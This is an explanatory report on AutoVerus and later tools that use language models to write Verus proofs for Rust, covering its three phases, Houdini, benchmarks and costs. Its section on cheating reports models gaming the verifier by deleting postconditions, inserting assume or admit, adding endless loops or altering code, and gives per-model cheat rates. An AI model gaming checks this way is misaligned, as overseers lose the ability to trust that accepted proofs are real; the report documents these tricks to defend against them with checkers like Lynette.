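# AutoVerus: using language models to write proofs for verified Rust code

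## What Verus checks and what someone has to write for it

AutoVerus uses a large language model to write correctness proofs for code in Rust, a programming language popular for low-level software such as operating-system components. Verus, an open-source verifier, checks those proofs. It takes a Rust program and a formal statement of what the program should do, and checks that the two agree before the program runs. Verus often can't finish this check unless someone writes hints into the code, sometimes a great many of them. AutoVerus tries to have a model write these hints.

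Yang, Li and colleagues first described the tool in *AutoVerus* in September 2024, and OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages and systems, published the paper in October 2025. The thirteen authors come from Microsoft Research, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Columbia University and the University of California, Irvine. Microsoft Research's project page lists a Distinguished Artifact Award from the conference and a plugin for the VS Code editor.

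The hints are worth automating because they take up more lines than the code. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024) report in *Verus* that a set of verified systems, including a storage system, a memory allocator and part of an operating system, needed 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of implementation, or about five to one. Some companies do this extra work where a bug would be very harmful. According to Parno (2026) in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, Amazon uses Verus on key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine, part of its cloud infrastructure.

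### Proofs and tests

Verus turns a function's code into logical formulas and checks them for every allowed input at once, without running the function. A test runs the function on inputs that somebody picked and compares the results with the expected ones, so it doesn't show what happens on other inputs.

The official Verus guide includes an example function, `octuple`, that multiplies a number by eight by doubling it three times. The number is an 8-bit signed integer, which can hold values from −128 to 127. A test with the input 10 returns 80 and passes, but Verus rejects the function because doubling an input of 100 gives 200, which doesn't fit. To get it accepted, the programmer adds a precondition (a `requires` clause) that limits the input to values from −16 to 15. A postcondition (an `ensures` clause) then states that the result is eight times the input. Preconditions and postconditions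 together form the specification.

Verus checks each function separately and uses only the specifications of the functions it calls. So until someone writes the postcondition of `octuple`, Verus rejects the true claim that `octuple(10)` equals 80. Verus can therefore reject correct code because nobody has written down a fact that a human reader would take for granted.

For the translation into formulas, Verus uses Floyd–Hoare logic, a standard set of rules for working out what must be true before a piece of code runs so that a given condition is true afterwards. For `octuple` the resulting claim comes to roughly this:

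for every integer x with −16 ≤ x < 16, the values 2x, 4x and 8x all lie between −128 and 127, and the result equals 8x.

Verus passes such claims to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which is an automatic logic engine with built-in procedures for subjects such as integer arithmetic. If Z3 proves every claim, Verus accepts the program. It then erases the specification and all the hints, together called ghost code. Only the original Rust remains, so verification adds nothing to the program's running time.

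### A digit counter, worked through

`octuple` needs no hints beyond its specification. Loops are another matter, and Yang and colleagues illustrate them with a function that counts the digits in a text. Its specification rests on a recursive definition, `cnt_dig`:

- for an empty sequence, `cnt_dig` is 0;
- for any other sequence, it is `cnt_dig` of the sequence without its last character, plus 1 if that last character is a digit.

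The executable function does the same job with a loop. The comments below mark the specification and proof lines; the rest is ordinary Rust.

```rust
fn count_digits(text: &Vec<char>) -> (ret: usize)
    ensures ret == cnt_dig(text@),            // SPECIFICATION
{
    let mut count = 0;                        // digits found so far
    let mut i = 0;                            // characters read so far
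    while i < text.len()
        invariant                             // PROOF: three loop invariants
            i <= text.len(),                  // (position stays in range)
            count <= i,                       // (count stays small)
            count == cnt_dig(text@.subrange(0, i as int)),
    {
        // character codes 48 to 57 are the digits 0 to 9
        if (text[i] as u8) >= 48 && (text[i] as u8) <= 57 { count += 1; }
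        i += 1;                               // PROOF: first assert follows
        assert(text@.subrange(0, i - 1 as int)
            == text@.subrange(0, i as int).drop_last());
    }                                         // PROOF: second assert follows
    assert(text@ == text@.subrange(0, i as int));
    count
}
```

`text` is a Rust vector, a list held in the computer's memory, and `text@` is the mathematical sequence with the same elements, as Verus' *Executable libraries* explains. The expression `text@.subrange(0, i as int)` is the first `i` characters of that sequence, with `i` converted from a machine integer to an unbounded mathematical one.

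A text can have any length, so the solver cannot follow the loop pass by pass. It relies on loop invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every pass and are proved by induction on the number of passes. The Verus guide's chapter *Loops and invariants* sets three conditions for them: they must hold when the loop begins, each pass must preserve them, and at the end they must be strong enough to prove whatever the function needs next.

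At the start of the digit counter, `count` and `i` are both 0, and all three invariants hold trivially. The loop stops when `i < text.len()` is false. Since `i <= text.len()` is still true, `i` must equal the length of the text. `count` is then the number of digits in the first `text.len()` characters, which is the whole text, as the postcondition requires.

The invariant `count <= i` is there to rule out overflow. The argument above doesn't use it, and a newcomer might leave it out. But `count` is a `usize`, which has a maximum value, and Verus requires a proof that `count += 1` never exceeds it. Inside the loop, the invariant gives `count` ≤ `i` < `text.len()`. The length is also a `usize`, so `count` is below the maximum and adding one can't overflow.

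The invariant `count <= i` is mathematically redundant, because `count` equals `cnt_dig` of the first `i` characters, and `i` characters cannot contain more than `i` digits. But deriving that bound from the recursive definition of `cnt_dig` takes a separate induction, and according to the guide, SMT solvers usually cannot do induction automatically. When the bound is written as an invariant, the solver only has to check that it holds before the loop starts and that each pass preserves it.

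Overflow has the same effect on code outside textbooks. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, the programming-language researcher Will Crichton (2026) describes building a compact set of numbers in both Verus and Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. He needed to divide by 64 and round up, but the usual formula, (d + 63) / 64, overflows when d is close to the maximum. The Verus version had to use a clumsier expression, while the Lean version kept the short one because its numbers have no upper limit.

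The two asserts look even odder because both state something obvious. They are unrelated to Rust's own `assert!`, which checks a condition while the program runs. The first states that the text read before the current pass equals the text read by the end of that pass, minus its last character. The solver needs this equality because the invariant uses the first form, while the definition of `cnt_dig` unfolds into the second form. The second assert states that the whole text equals its first `i` characters once the loop has ended.

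Verus' *Specification libraries* explains that when a program constructs two sequences in different ways, the solver does not in general deduce that they are equal, even if every element matches. An assert makes the solver compare them. Inside an assert, according to Verus' *Equality via extensionality*, `==` between sequences means equality element by element, which the solver can check and then use in the rest of the proof.

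This results from a design choice about speed. The solver can use a statement of the form "for every x" only after picking particular values for x, which it does by matching a pattern called a trigger. If the trigger is `f(x)`, then the appearance of `f(3)` in a proof makes the solver try x = 3. Choosing triggers liberally lets the solver finish more small proofs alone, but on large systems it produces so many cases that the solver runs out of time. Lattuada and colleagues therefore made Verus select as few triggers as possible, which requires more initial work on small projects but improves performance on large ones. As a result, Verus often checks a function in about a second, but the programmer has to write lines like these two asserts.

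### The task

AutoVerus takes a file containing a single Rust function and its specification, including helper definitions such as `cnt_dig`, and returns the same file with the missing proof annotations filled in. In the digit counter, those are the three invariants and the two asserts. Harder functions may also need lemmas, which are separately proved helper statements that Verus calls proof functions. The task assumes that the specification captures the intended behavior.

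An answer counts as correct if it leaves the code and the specification unchanged, compiles, and passes Verus in full. It also must not contain `assume`, a command that makes the solver accept a statement without proof. Programmers use `assume` as a placeholder while they work, but it can lead Verus to accept false statements. In the guide's example, Verus accepts that 2 + 2 = 5 after `assume(false)`.

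Verus checks proofs automatically, so a language model can fail many times without taking up anyone's attention. But these rules also require the model to leave the original program unchanged, which models of the time had trouble doing. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a loop that treats its first pass differently from the others, the model tended to move the special case before the loop. That may be a reasonable way to tidy up a program, but it leaves the original program unproved.

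### Why the models of 2024 struggled

In 2024, language models had few examples of Verus code to learn from, although they already wrote ordinary Rust well and Verus keeps most of Rust's syntax. Yang and colleagues found fewer than ten projects on GitHub that used Verus, whose development had begun only about three years earlier. Older verification languages such as Lean, Coq and Dafny each had hundreds of projects there, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of files. The Verus projects were also large systems whose parts depended on one another, and the team tried but failed to extract self-contained exercises from them.

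Verus's resemblance to Rust also led models to make mistakes. `text.len()` works in both executable and ghost code because Verus supplies a mathematical counterpart to Rust's length function. `text.subrange(...)` looks just as plausible but does not compile, because only the sequence `text@` has that operation. Models often called executable functions from ghost code, which Verus does not allow. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind AutoVerus, would write `seq[..x]` for the first x elements, which is valid in Rust but not in Verus. Models also left out conversions such as `i as int`, which ordinary Rust does not require.

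A third difficulty is judging progress from Verus's feedback. In Lean or Coq, the user applies one proof step at a time and sees the remaining goal change, so they can tell fairly clearly whether a step helped. Verus reports which conditions failed and where. This helps the user find a gap, but it is a poor measure of how much work is left, because fixing one error can expose another, and a draft with two errors may be closer to a proof than a draft with one.

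Some of this is more dated than the rest. In December 2026 Crichton still describes specifications and executable code in Verus as different languages, and still found that the Verus library had no specification for `div_ceil`, a common Rust function. But Crichton, who admits to knowing very little about Verus, wrote most of the specifications by hand and relied heavily on AI for the proofs.

### The 2023 prototype

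Three of the AutoVerus researchers had tried the problem a year earlier. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Proof Synthesis in Rust*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) combined GPT-4 with static analysis, in which a conventional program inspects code without running it. A human developer handled whatever the two could not finish.

One example in the AutoVerus paper reverses a list by swapping elements from the outside in. GPT-4 wrote four of the five invariants but missed the one stating that the middle of the list has not changed yet. Human developers often omit it too. GPT-4 added it when given the error messages from Verus.

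This stopped working on longer programs, because GPT-4 lost track of facts from earlier in the code and struggled with many errors at once. Yao and colleagues therefore divided each program into segments around its loops. GPT-4 first proposed what should be true at the end of each segment, which became the starting assumption for the next, and then wrote a proof for each segment separately. The static analysis added facts that the model tended to overlook. Verus checks a loop separately from the function around it, so a precondition such as an upper limit on the list's length does not apply inside the loop unless someone repeats it as an invariant. The tool copied a precondition into a loop whenever the loop read any of the precondition's variables and changed none of them.

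The test set was 20 small programs that manipulate vectors, translated from C and cut into 110 segments. Half contained no loop and needed no hints. Of the other 55, GPT-4's first answer passed for 18, and another 20 passed after the copying step, a round of error messages, or both. The developer corrected the proofs for 16, and one remained unproved because of a bug in the Rust code. The developer had to correct 55 lines in total, whereas writing the proofs from scratch would have taken 334.

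The result was weaker when counted by whole programs, as only 3 of the 20 passed verification without human help. That number rose to 14 with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and two extra attempts after each failure. Yao and colleagues read this as a sign that the approach improves as models do. That is plausible, but the model and the number of attempts changed at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

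The prototype handled only single functions over vectors, and its successes relied on what GPT-4 already did well. GPT-4 was better at writing invariants and postconditions than at writing triggers, asserts that guide the solver through "for every" statements, or proofs about nonlinear arithmetic. Invariants alone are not enough to verify the digit counter. AutoVerus adds most of the remaining annotations in the last of its three phases, when it repairs a draft proof one error at a time.

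## How AutoVerus writes a proof, step by step

AutoVerus uses GPT-4o to build a proof in three phases. Yang and colleagues modelled the phases on human experts, who write a rough proof, improve it with general rules of thumb, and then debug it using the error messages from Verus. Each phase uses agents, each of which is a single call to GPT-4o with fixed instructions for one kind of step. An ordinary program decides which call comes next. AutoVerus stops as soon as Verus accepts a draft, so the easiest tasks finish in the first phase.

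To test the tool, the team assembled Verus-Bench, a set of 150 small proof tasks drawn from existing programming and verification benchmarks. AutoVerus proved more than 90% of them. The team also changed parts of the tool one at a time and counted how many fewer tasks it proved, which gives some idea of what each part contributes.

### Phase 1: five drafts instead of one

The first agent writes loop invariants and leaves most other annotations for later. It produces five drafts of the file, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near 0 the drafts would be almost the same, while at 1.0 they vary a good deal. On a sample of 30 tasks, AutoVerus proved 26 at a temperature of 1.0 and 21 at 0.1. The gap could partly be luck in such a small sample, but it fits the design, which relies on drafts with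 different mistakes.

AutoVerus first discards unusable drafts, such as those that alter the program. It runs Verus on the rest and scores each by the number of functions Verus verified and the number of errors that remain. Drafts with more verified functions rank higher, and fewer errors breaks a tie. For example, a draft that scores (4, 2), with four functions verified and two errors left, ranks above one that scores (3, 2).

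AutoVerus proved 12 fewer tasks when Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the best of its own drafts instead of relying on Verus. This was the larger of the two losses they measured for changes to the early phases. Running Verus on a small file takes little compute, and its error count, though a rough measure of progress, was evidently a better guide than GPT-4o's selections.

AutoVerus then tries to merge the drafts. Loop invariants are well suited to merging because each is a separate statement and a loop can have any number of them. For one task from Diffy, a set of array programs for testing verification tools, two of the model's drafts scored (4, 2) and (3, 2), so neither was a proof. AutoVerus combined their annotations, and the merged file scored (5, 0), which is a complete proof. The lower-ranked draft contained something the better one lacked, which would have been lost if AutoVerus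 had kept only the better draft.

### Removing false invariants with Houdini

Merging can also combine the mistakes of several drafts. A single false invariant is enough for Verus to reject the file, even if the others would prove everything. AutoVerus deals with this using Houdini, an algorithm that Flanagan and Leino (2000) designed for a checker of Java programs in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*. Their tool generated many candidate annotations from simple patterns, such as "this number is at least 0", ran the checker, deleted every candidate that the checker refuted, and repeated this until nothing more failed.

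*Invariant Generation Using Houdini*, a lecture by Donaldson, uses a worked example to show why one round is not enough. A loop runs 10,000 times, and its counter `i` starts at 0 and goes up by one on each pass. Three other variables start as x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3. On each pass, x takes the value of y, y takes the value of z, and z takes the old value of x. Houdini starts with seven guesses: `i == 0`, `i != 0`, `i >= 0`, `i > 0`, `i < 10000`, `i <= 10000` and `x != y`.

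| Check | Guesses that fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `i != 0`, `i > 0` | `i` is 0 when the loop begins |
| 2 | `i == 0`, `x != y` | `i` is 1 after one pass; x and y become equal if y and z were equal before |
| 3 | `i < 10000` | the last pass raises `i` from 9,999 to 10,000 |
| 4 | none | `i >= 0` and `i <= 10000` remain |

The first check does not reject the guess `i == 0`, even though it is wrong. The checker tests a pass through the loop by assuming that all the guesses hold at the start and checking whether they still hold at the end. In the first check, the assumptions include both `i == 0` and `i != 0`. These contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so no guess can fail at the end of a pass. In the second check, `i < 10000` cannot fail at the end of a pass while `i == 0` is assumed, because a counter that starts the pass at 0 ends it at 1. Deleting one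 guess can therefore expose another bad one.

The process must end, because every round except the last deletes at least one guess. The guesses that remain form the largest self-supporting group. A group is self-supporting if all its members hold at the start of the loop and assuming only them is enough to prove them again after one pass. Assuming further guesses as well can't make that proof fail, so Houdini never removes a member of such a group. The union of two self-supporting groups is also self-supporting, so there is a single largest one.

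This largest group can still leave out true statements. In Donaldson's loop, x and y always differ, since the values 1, 2 and 3 only change places. But knowing only that `x != y` before a pass doesn't prove that it holds afterwards, because y and z could be equal. If the list had also contained `y != z` and `z != x`, Houdini would have kept all three. Houdini cannot add missing guesses, so Donaldson recommends guessing aggressively, even though this requires more calls to the solver. In AutoVerus the language model supplies the guesses, and it can base them on what the program means, whereas Flanagan and Leino used only fixed patterns.

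### Phase 2: four common omissions

If no draft is a proof yet, AutoVerus passes the best draft through four refinement agents in turn. Each agent checks for one mistake that models, and often people, make in loop invariants, without using error messages.

- **Unchanged inputs.** The first agent copies facts from the precondition into every loop that needs them, such as an upper limit on an input that the loop never changes. The 2023 prototype used static analysis for this.
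- **Array lengths.** The second agent adds an invariant giving the length of each array that a loop uses. Without it, Verus often cannot tell that an index stays in range.
- **"For every" statements.** The third agent checks how much of an array such a statement covers. If the loop only reads the array, a known property of its elements should cover all of them, including those that the loop has not reached.
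- **Special first passes.** The fourth agent looks for loops whose first pass differs from the others. In a loop that finds the largest number in a list, "the current maximum is one of the numbers read so far" is false before the first pass, when the loop has read nothing. The agent would add a condition: if `i > 0`, then the statement holds.

The last agent deals with the kind of loop for which GPT-4 preferred to rewrite the program.

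AutoVerus checks the file after each agent and restores the earlier version if the change broke something, for instance if the file no longer compiles. This limits the damage when an agent applies its rule to a loop that doesn't need it.

When Yang and colleagues merged the two phases by putting all of this advice into the phase 1 prompt, AutoVerus needed several fewer calls to the model but proved 7 fewer tasks. GPT-4o apparently followed a single instruction about a finished draft more reliably than a long list of instructions while writing one. The effect is modest, about one in twenty of the tasks in the whole benchmark, and may be specific to models of that generation.

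### Phase 3: one error at a time

From here on, AutoVerus uses Verus's error messages to repair the proof. It has a separate repair agent for each type of error, with instructions written for that type. The types include a failed precondition, a failed postcondition, a failed assert, a possible arithmetic overflow and an invariant that does not hold. AutoVerus must first fix errors that stop the file from compiling, such as mismatched number types, because Verus cannot check a proof in a file that does not compile.

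The separate agents make sense because similar-looking errors can need opposite fixes. An invariant that fails before the first pass through the loop is usually false as written, so the agent has to weaken or correct it. One that fails at the end of a pass may be true but impossible to prove without other invariants, like `x != y` in Donaldson's loop. The agent then has to add more invariants, which Houdini cannot do.

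To test whether the specialisation mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced all the repair agents with one debugger that used the same instructions for every type of error. It proved 17 of the 37 tasks that needed phase 3. Verus's messages alone were therefore enough for those 17, and the other 20 depended on the advice about what each type of error usually means.

After every repair, AutoVerus runs Verus again and compares the scores. It prefers the draft with the fewest errors. If a repair makes things worse, AutoVerus discards it and continues from the earlier draft. The phase ends when Verus accepts the file or after ten rounds. The limit is necessary because a repair can keep failing in the same way, and the error message doesn't show whether the next attempt will differ.

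The team's later work found weaknesses in both the choice of agent and the scoring rule. For *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) collected 849 harder tasks from eight real Rust systems and interviewed the developers of two of those systems about how they had written their proofs. The developers often split one hard statement into several easier ones, which temporarily raises the number of errors. A tool that favours the fewest errors will tend to reject that step. The type of error is also a less reliable guide to the fix in a larger proof, since a failed assert might need induction, a division into cases or a special solver for arithmetic on bits. Their new tool, VeruSAGE, has 16 agents for failed asserts alone and a planning agent that chooses among them. Fixed procedures of this kind later turned out to hinder the strongest models.

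### The Fibonacci proof

One of the Verus-Bench tasks that needed repair fills a list with the first n Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), each the sum of the two before it. The list holds 32-bit integers, and the precondition requires the n-th number to fit into 32 bits. The loop adds the previous two entries to get entry i, and Verus has to prove that this addition cannot overflow.

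A human reader would see at once that if the n-th Fibonacci number fits, the i-th one does too, because the loop only runs while i is below n and Fibonacci numbers never get smaller. For Verus, somebody has to write out each part of that argument. One invariant must state that the entries so far match the mathematical definition `fibo`, so that the sum equals `fibo(i)`. Another must repeat the limit on `fibo(n)` from the precondition. The proof must also include the claim that `fibo(i)` is at most `fibo(n)`.

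Writing this claim as an assert only replaces the overflow error with a failed assert, because the claim needs induction. That calls for a lemma, which in Verus can look like this:

```rust
proof fn fibo_is_monotonic(i: int, j: int)
    requires 0 <= i <= j,
    ensures fibo(i) <= fibo(j),
    decreases j - i,                      // the gap shrinks at each step
{
    if i < j {
        fibo_is_monotonic(i, j - 1);      // gives fibo(i) <= fibo(j - 1)
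    }
}
```

The lemma calls itself, which is how Verus expresses induction. If i and j are equal, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the inner call shows that `fibo(i)` is at most `fibo(j - 1)`. For j of 2 or more, `fibo(j)` equals `fibo(j - 1)` plus `fibo(j - 2)`, and `fibo(j - 2)` is never negative, so `fibo(j)` is at least `fibo(j - 1)`. For j = 1, the solver compares 0 with 1. The `decreases` line lets Verus confirm that the calls end. Without this check, the lemma could "prove" anything by calling itself forever. The loop then needs one more line, a call to the lemma with i and n.

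AutoVerus completed the Fibonacci proof in the fifth round of repair. Such a proof takes several rounds because its missing pieces can appear as different types of error, and the later errors appear only after an earlier repair adds the statement that causes them. Verus may first report an overflow, then a failed assert, then a lemma whose postcondition it cannot yet prove. AutoVerus sends each type of error to a different agent.

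### Cheating and the Lynette checker

In all three phases, AutoVerus favors drafts that Verus accepts, and there are easier ways to get a file accepted than proving it. The model can change the code or the specification, or assume what it was supposed to prove. This report calls all of these cheating, whether or not they are intentional, so even a model that only tidies up a loop is cheating.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several different tricks found while training models to write Verus proofs. The most common was to change the specification. One model deleted the keyword `ensures`, so everything the function had to guarantee became something it could assume. Another model wrote the required result into an `assume` at the end of the function. A third inserted an endless loop just before the function returned.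 Code after an endless loop never runs, so Verus accepted every claim about the returned value. Verus now prevents this by requiring a proof that loops end.

Changes to the code can be much harder to spot. *DafnyPro* (2026), a study of the older verification language Dafny, gives an example of the model changing a variable's starting value from `a+1` to `a`. The altered code can be proved with a simple invariant, while the original needs a clumsier one because the variable can start one past the end of the range.

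AutoVerus screens its drafts with a checker called Lynette, which does not use a language model. Lynette erases the ghost code from the original file and from the draft, then compares the Rust code that remains. A plain text comparison would not work because every legitimate proof changes the file. Lynette also compares the two specifications, and AutoVerus checks for assumptions. In the team's experiments, Lynette rejected 326 of 2,637 candidates, or about one in eight. Without it, some of those files could have counted as proofs.

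Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues were still using Lynette two years later, in *TLA-Verus* (2026), for proofs about distributed systems. They point out that Lynette's comparison deliberately ignores what is inside a proof, so that a model can prove a lemma in any way. A model could therefore hide `admit()` there, a command that makes Verus accept the current goal without proof. They added a second check that rejects any such command that appears in the answer but not in the original task. In one experiment they used a simpler safeguard. The model returned only the body of the proof, and their program inserted it into an untouched copy of the file.

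Newer models still cheat. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues gave the VeruSAGE-Bench tasks to coding agents, which are general-purpose programs in which a model reads files, runs Verus and chooses its own next step. Without a cheat checker, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2%. When the prompt told the agents to run a checker before finishing and undo any illegal changes, every model's rate fell below 1.5%. These rates are not comparable with Lynette's one in eight, which counts intermediate drafts, because AutoVerus produces many drafts for each task.

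The remaining cases tended to occur when the model could not find a proof, so proofs for hard tasks are the most suspect. Checkers can also reject correct proofs, as the one in VeruSAGE sometimes did. That wastes a good answer, but a missed cheat does more harm, especially in training. Di and colleagues found that models trained on their own accepted proofs cheat more and more unless a checker first removes the cheats from the training data.

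## How often the proofs succeed, and which methods do best

With GPT-4o, AutoVerus proved 137 of the 150 tasks in Verus-Bench, a high score for 2024. Those tasks were small, though, and AutoVerus later proved only one in five tasks taken from real systems. Newer models working as coding agents have proved more than 90% of those harder tasks, at a much higher cost per proof.

### Verus-Bench

Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard*, a page on its public ranking of proof tools, lists four sources for the benchmark's tasks. MBPP, a collection of beginner programming exercises, supplied 78 tasks, and Diffy supplied 38. Another 11 came from CloverBench, a set of small textbook programs, and the last 23 came from various sources such as the Verus documentation. The average proof is about ten lines long. Yang and colleagues left out every task that Verus could check without hints, because a tool could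 pass those by returning the file unchanged.

A benchmark built by a tool's own designers can overstate how well the tool works. To limit this, people who had not designed AutoVerus assembled much of the benchmark, and the team used none of its tasks as examples in the agents' instructions. The answers could also have been in GPT-4o's training data. This is less likely because most of the tasks were newly translated into Verus, although some were already public in other languages.

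AutoVerus proved 137 tasks, 122 of them at the first attempt. Prompting GPT-4o repeatedly without the three phases proved 67, so the phases roughly doubled the number of proofs on these small programs. The whole run cost about $37, or 27 cents per proof, and more than half of the tasks took less than 30 seconds or three calls to the model.

Of the 13 tasks that AutoVerus never proved, six failed because of overflow, five because GPT-4o lacked the necessary knowledge of Verus's standard library, and only two because of complex logic.

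AutoVerus scored much lower in later tests. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran it with GPT-4o on the 146 tasks that still worked with a newer version of Verus, and it proved 39%. Two of the AutoVerus researchers were on this team, so it had no obvious reason to run the older tool badly. The team attributes the drop partly to changes in Verus. For example, *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent versions require a `decreases` line in places where older programs had none. Liu, Wang and colleagues revised more than 400 lines of Verus-Bench to bring it up to date.

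In the same rerun, a simple loop that showed the model its error messages and asked for a repair beat AutoVerus with all five models tested. With Sonnet 4.5, the loop proved 84% and AutoVerus 75%. The 137 proofs are therefore good evidence of how well AutoVerus works with GPT-4o and the 2024 version of Verus. But its hand-written advice needs upkeep, and stronger models gain less from it.

### Tasks from real systems

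Verus-Bench covers mostly small programs. The 849 tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench come from operating systems, storage systems and other verified Rust projects. In their 2026 revision, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues report that the average task has 498 lines of specification in a 954-line file, compared with 8 lines in a 52-line file for Verus-Bench.

Loop invariants make up 64% of the proof lines in Verus-Bench but less than 2% in VeruSAGE-Bench, because system code has few loops. The human-written proofs in VeruSAGE-Bench use 2.6 lemmas per task on average, while the small tasks in Verus-Bench almost never need one. Much of AutoVerus's design is therefore of little use on VeruSAGE-Bench, because its first two phases deal with loop invariants. With OpenAI's o4-mini, AutoVerus proved 20% of the VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, and only 6% of those from the hardest project.

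Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, proved 94% of the tasks. It ran in an ordinary coding agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI, with a short prompt to keep going until Verus reported no errors and not to cheat. It could run Verus and the cheat checker, and it could read a copy of the Verus library, of which GPT-4o's knowledge had been too limited. The average task took 15 minutes and cost $13.65.

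Most of the eight systems were already public, so a model might have memorised their proofs. The exception was Atmosphere, an operating system whose developers shared the code before releasing it. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the Atmosphere tasks, about the same as on the other systems, which suggests that it did not depend on memorised proofs. Sonnet 4.5 does not appear to have relied on them either, since half of its proofs shared no more than 6.5% of their lines with the human versions.

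Sonnet 4.5's proofs were also longer, with a median of 24 added lines against 9 for the human experts. In one example, a library lemma was enough to complete the proof, but 16 more lines of argument followed it. Models often fail to predict which facts the solver can derive on its own, so they write down everything that might help. Verus accepts such proofs, but people may find them tedious to read and maintain.

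### Missing lemmas and unfinished proofs

The model had some human help in reaching the 94% success rate. When the original proof used lemmas, the task file keeps their statements and the model may rely on them without proving them, so someone has already broken the problem into manageable pieces. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues deleted these lemmas from the 460 tasks that had them to make a harder version.

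On those 460 tasks, Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71% to 57%, while Opus 4.5's fell only from 92% to 87%, though Opus now cost $52 per task. On the hardest project, Anvil's controllers, Opus proved 41% of the tasks at $96 per task. These controllers manage programs on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. One failed Opus attempt cost more than $500 and ended with a report that the solver could not connect the facts.

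Anvil is hard because its proofs must show that every possible step of the system preserves a property. The desired property may be true but too weak to prove by induction, like `x != y` in Donaldson's three-variable loop. The prover then has to find a stronger statement that every step preserves, and it is unnatural to try to prove more than the task requires. Finding such statements automatically is still a research problem.

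Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues also tried Sonnet 4.5 on proofs that Atmosphere's developers had not finished. It completed 33. Ten were lemmas in a single file, and together they took 12 minutes and cost $11. The other 23 came from a group of 25 functions, at an average cost of $8.45 each.

Five of the lemmas in that file needed different specifications. One stated that if you remove the first element of a list, the rest of the list does not contain that element, which is false for the list [1, 1]. After several failed proofs, Sonnet found this counterexample and proposed requiring that the list have no duplicates. Human experts agreed with all five changes. The benchmark counts changing a specification as cheating, but these changes were correct, though they needed a person to confirm them.

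For 17 of the functions, the developers had written most of a proof but left one or two assumptions in it. Sonnet proved 16 of these functions when it could see the partial proof, but only 6 when it started from nothing.

### Tailored pipelines and coding agents

The results of VeruSAGE, the extended version of AutoVerus, show when a fixed procedure helps. The cost per proof below is the average cost per task divided by the success rate, so it includes money spent on failed tasks.

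| Model | Coding agent: proved | Cost per proof | VeruSAGE: proved | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | $4.76 | 41% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | $2.60 | 56% | $0.93 |
| Sonnet 4 | 64% | $10.39 | 58% | $2.97 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $6.93 | 67% | $2.19 |
| Opus 4.5 | 94% | $14.52 | not run | not run |

The VeruSAGE pipeline could fix two problems that o4-mini had when it worked without the pipeline. In 38% of tasks, o4-mini's final answer still contained syntax errors, which VeruSAGE has agents to repair. o4-mini also stopped early, running Verus fewer than three times per task on Anvil's controllers, while Sonnet 4.5 ran it almost 14 times. VeruSAGE keeps a model working until it succeeds or reaches 20 steps or 20 minutes.

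Sonnet 4.5 made syntax errors in fewer than 1% of its final answers and did not need to be told to continue. The VeruSAGE pipeline mostly hindered it. In one task from a memory allocator, the pipeline had it fix one error at a time, and it found the proof after ten steps, past the 20-minute limit. Working as a coding agent instead, it wrote 53 lines of changes and finished in two and a half minutes, on its third try.

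The coding agent had no such time limit, so the limit probably accounts for some of Sonnet's drop from 81% to 67%. The pipeline also cost less for every model, because it sends short, focused prompts instead of letting the model choose what to read. The model mattered more than the procedure. Success rates with the coding agent ranged from 17% to 94% across models, while switching procedures changed a model's success rate by at most 24 points.

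### Training, retrieval and counterexamples

Some other teams have tried to improve cheaper models by training them on proofs that Verus has already accepted. SAFE had a model write proofs for about 21,000 small Rust programs and trained it on the roughly 10,000 successful proofs. AlphaVerus translated 247 small programs from Dafny. VeruSyn, by Di and colleagues, has a model write both the programs and the proofs, guided partly by the Verus tutorial. This produced 6.9 million examples, to which VeruSyn adds 4,557 records of Sonnet 4.5's reasoning as it worked out a proof.

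Di and colleagues trained the same small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, separately on data from AlphaVerus, SAFE and VeruSyn. They tested it on 560 tasks from VeruSAGE-Bench, with up to 600 answers per task. Before this training, the model proved 19% of the tasks. AlphaVerus's data lowered this to 15% and SAFE's to 11%, while VeruSyn's raised it to 49%. On Verus-Bench, however, SAFE's data raised the model's score from 14% to 70%, so training on small programs did not carry over to large ones. VeruSyn's reasoning records helped most on system code. Training on them alone gave 41%, compared with 20% for its 6.9 million programs alone.

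The VeruSyn model costs $0.61 per task, before counting the cost of training it. That is about a ninth of what Sonnet 4.5 costs as a coding agent, but the VeruSyn model proves far fewer tasks. The project-by-project results of Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues imply that Sonnet as a coding agent proved about 83% of the same 560 tasks for a little over $5 each. Sonnet did worse in the test that included the VeruSyn model, proving 54% at $39.24 per task, but that test used Sonnet wastefully, by sampling hundreds of answers without a coding agent.

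Retrieval gives the model relevant material from the project it is working on. RagVerus added this to AutoVerus and GPT-4o by fetching related code and similar proofs, but success rates stayed below 20% on system projects. KVerus follows the references from a function to the definitions it depends on, up to three steps away. It also has a model write a plain description of each undocumented lemma so that a search can find it. Liu and colleagues report that KVerus proved 51.0% of tasks that span several files, compared with 4.5% for repeated prompting. On single-file tasks, KVerus proved 80.2% and AutoVerus 56.9%.

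KVerus also verified 23 functions in the memory-management code of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust, and the kernel's developers accepted the proofs after review. Some of the proofs needed tidying first, and a person had to correct some of the specifications.

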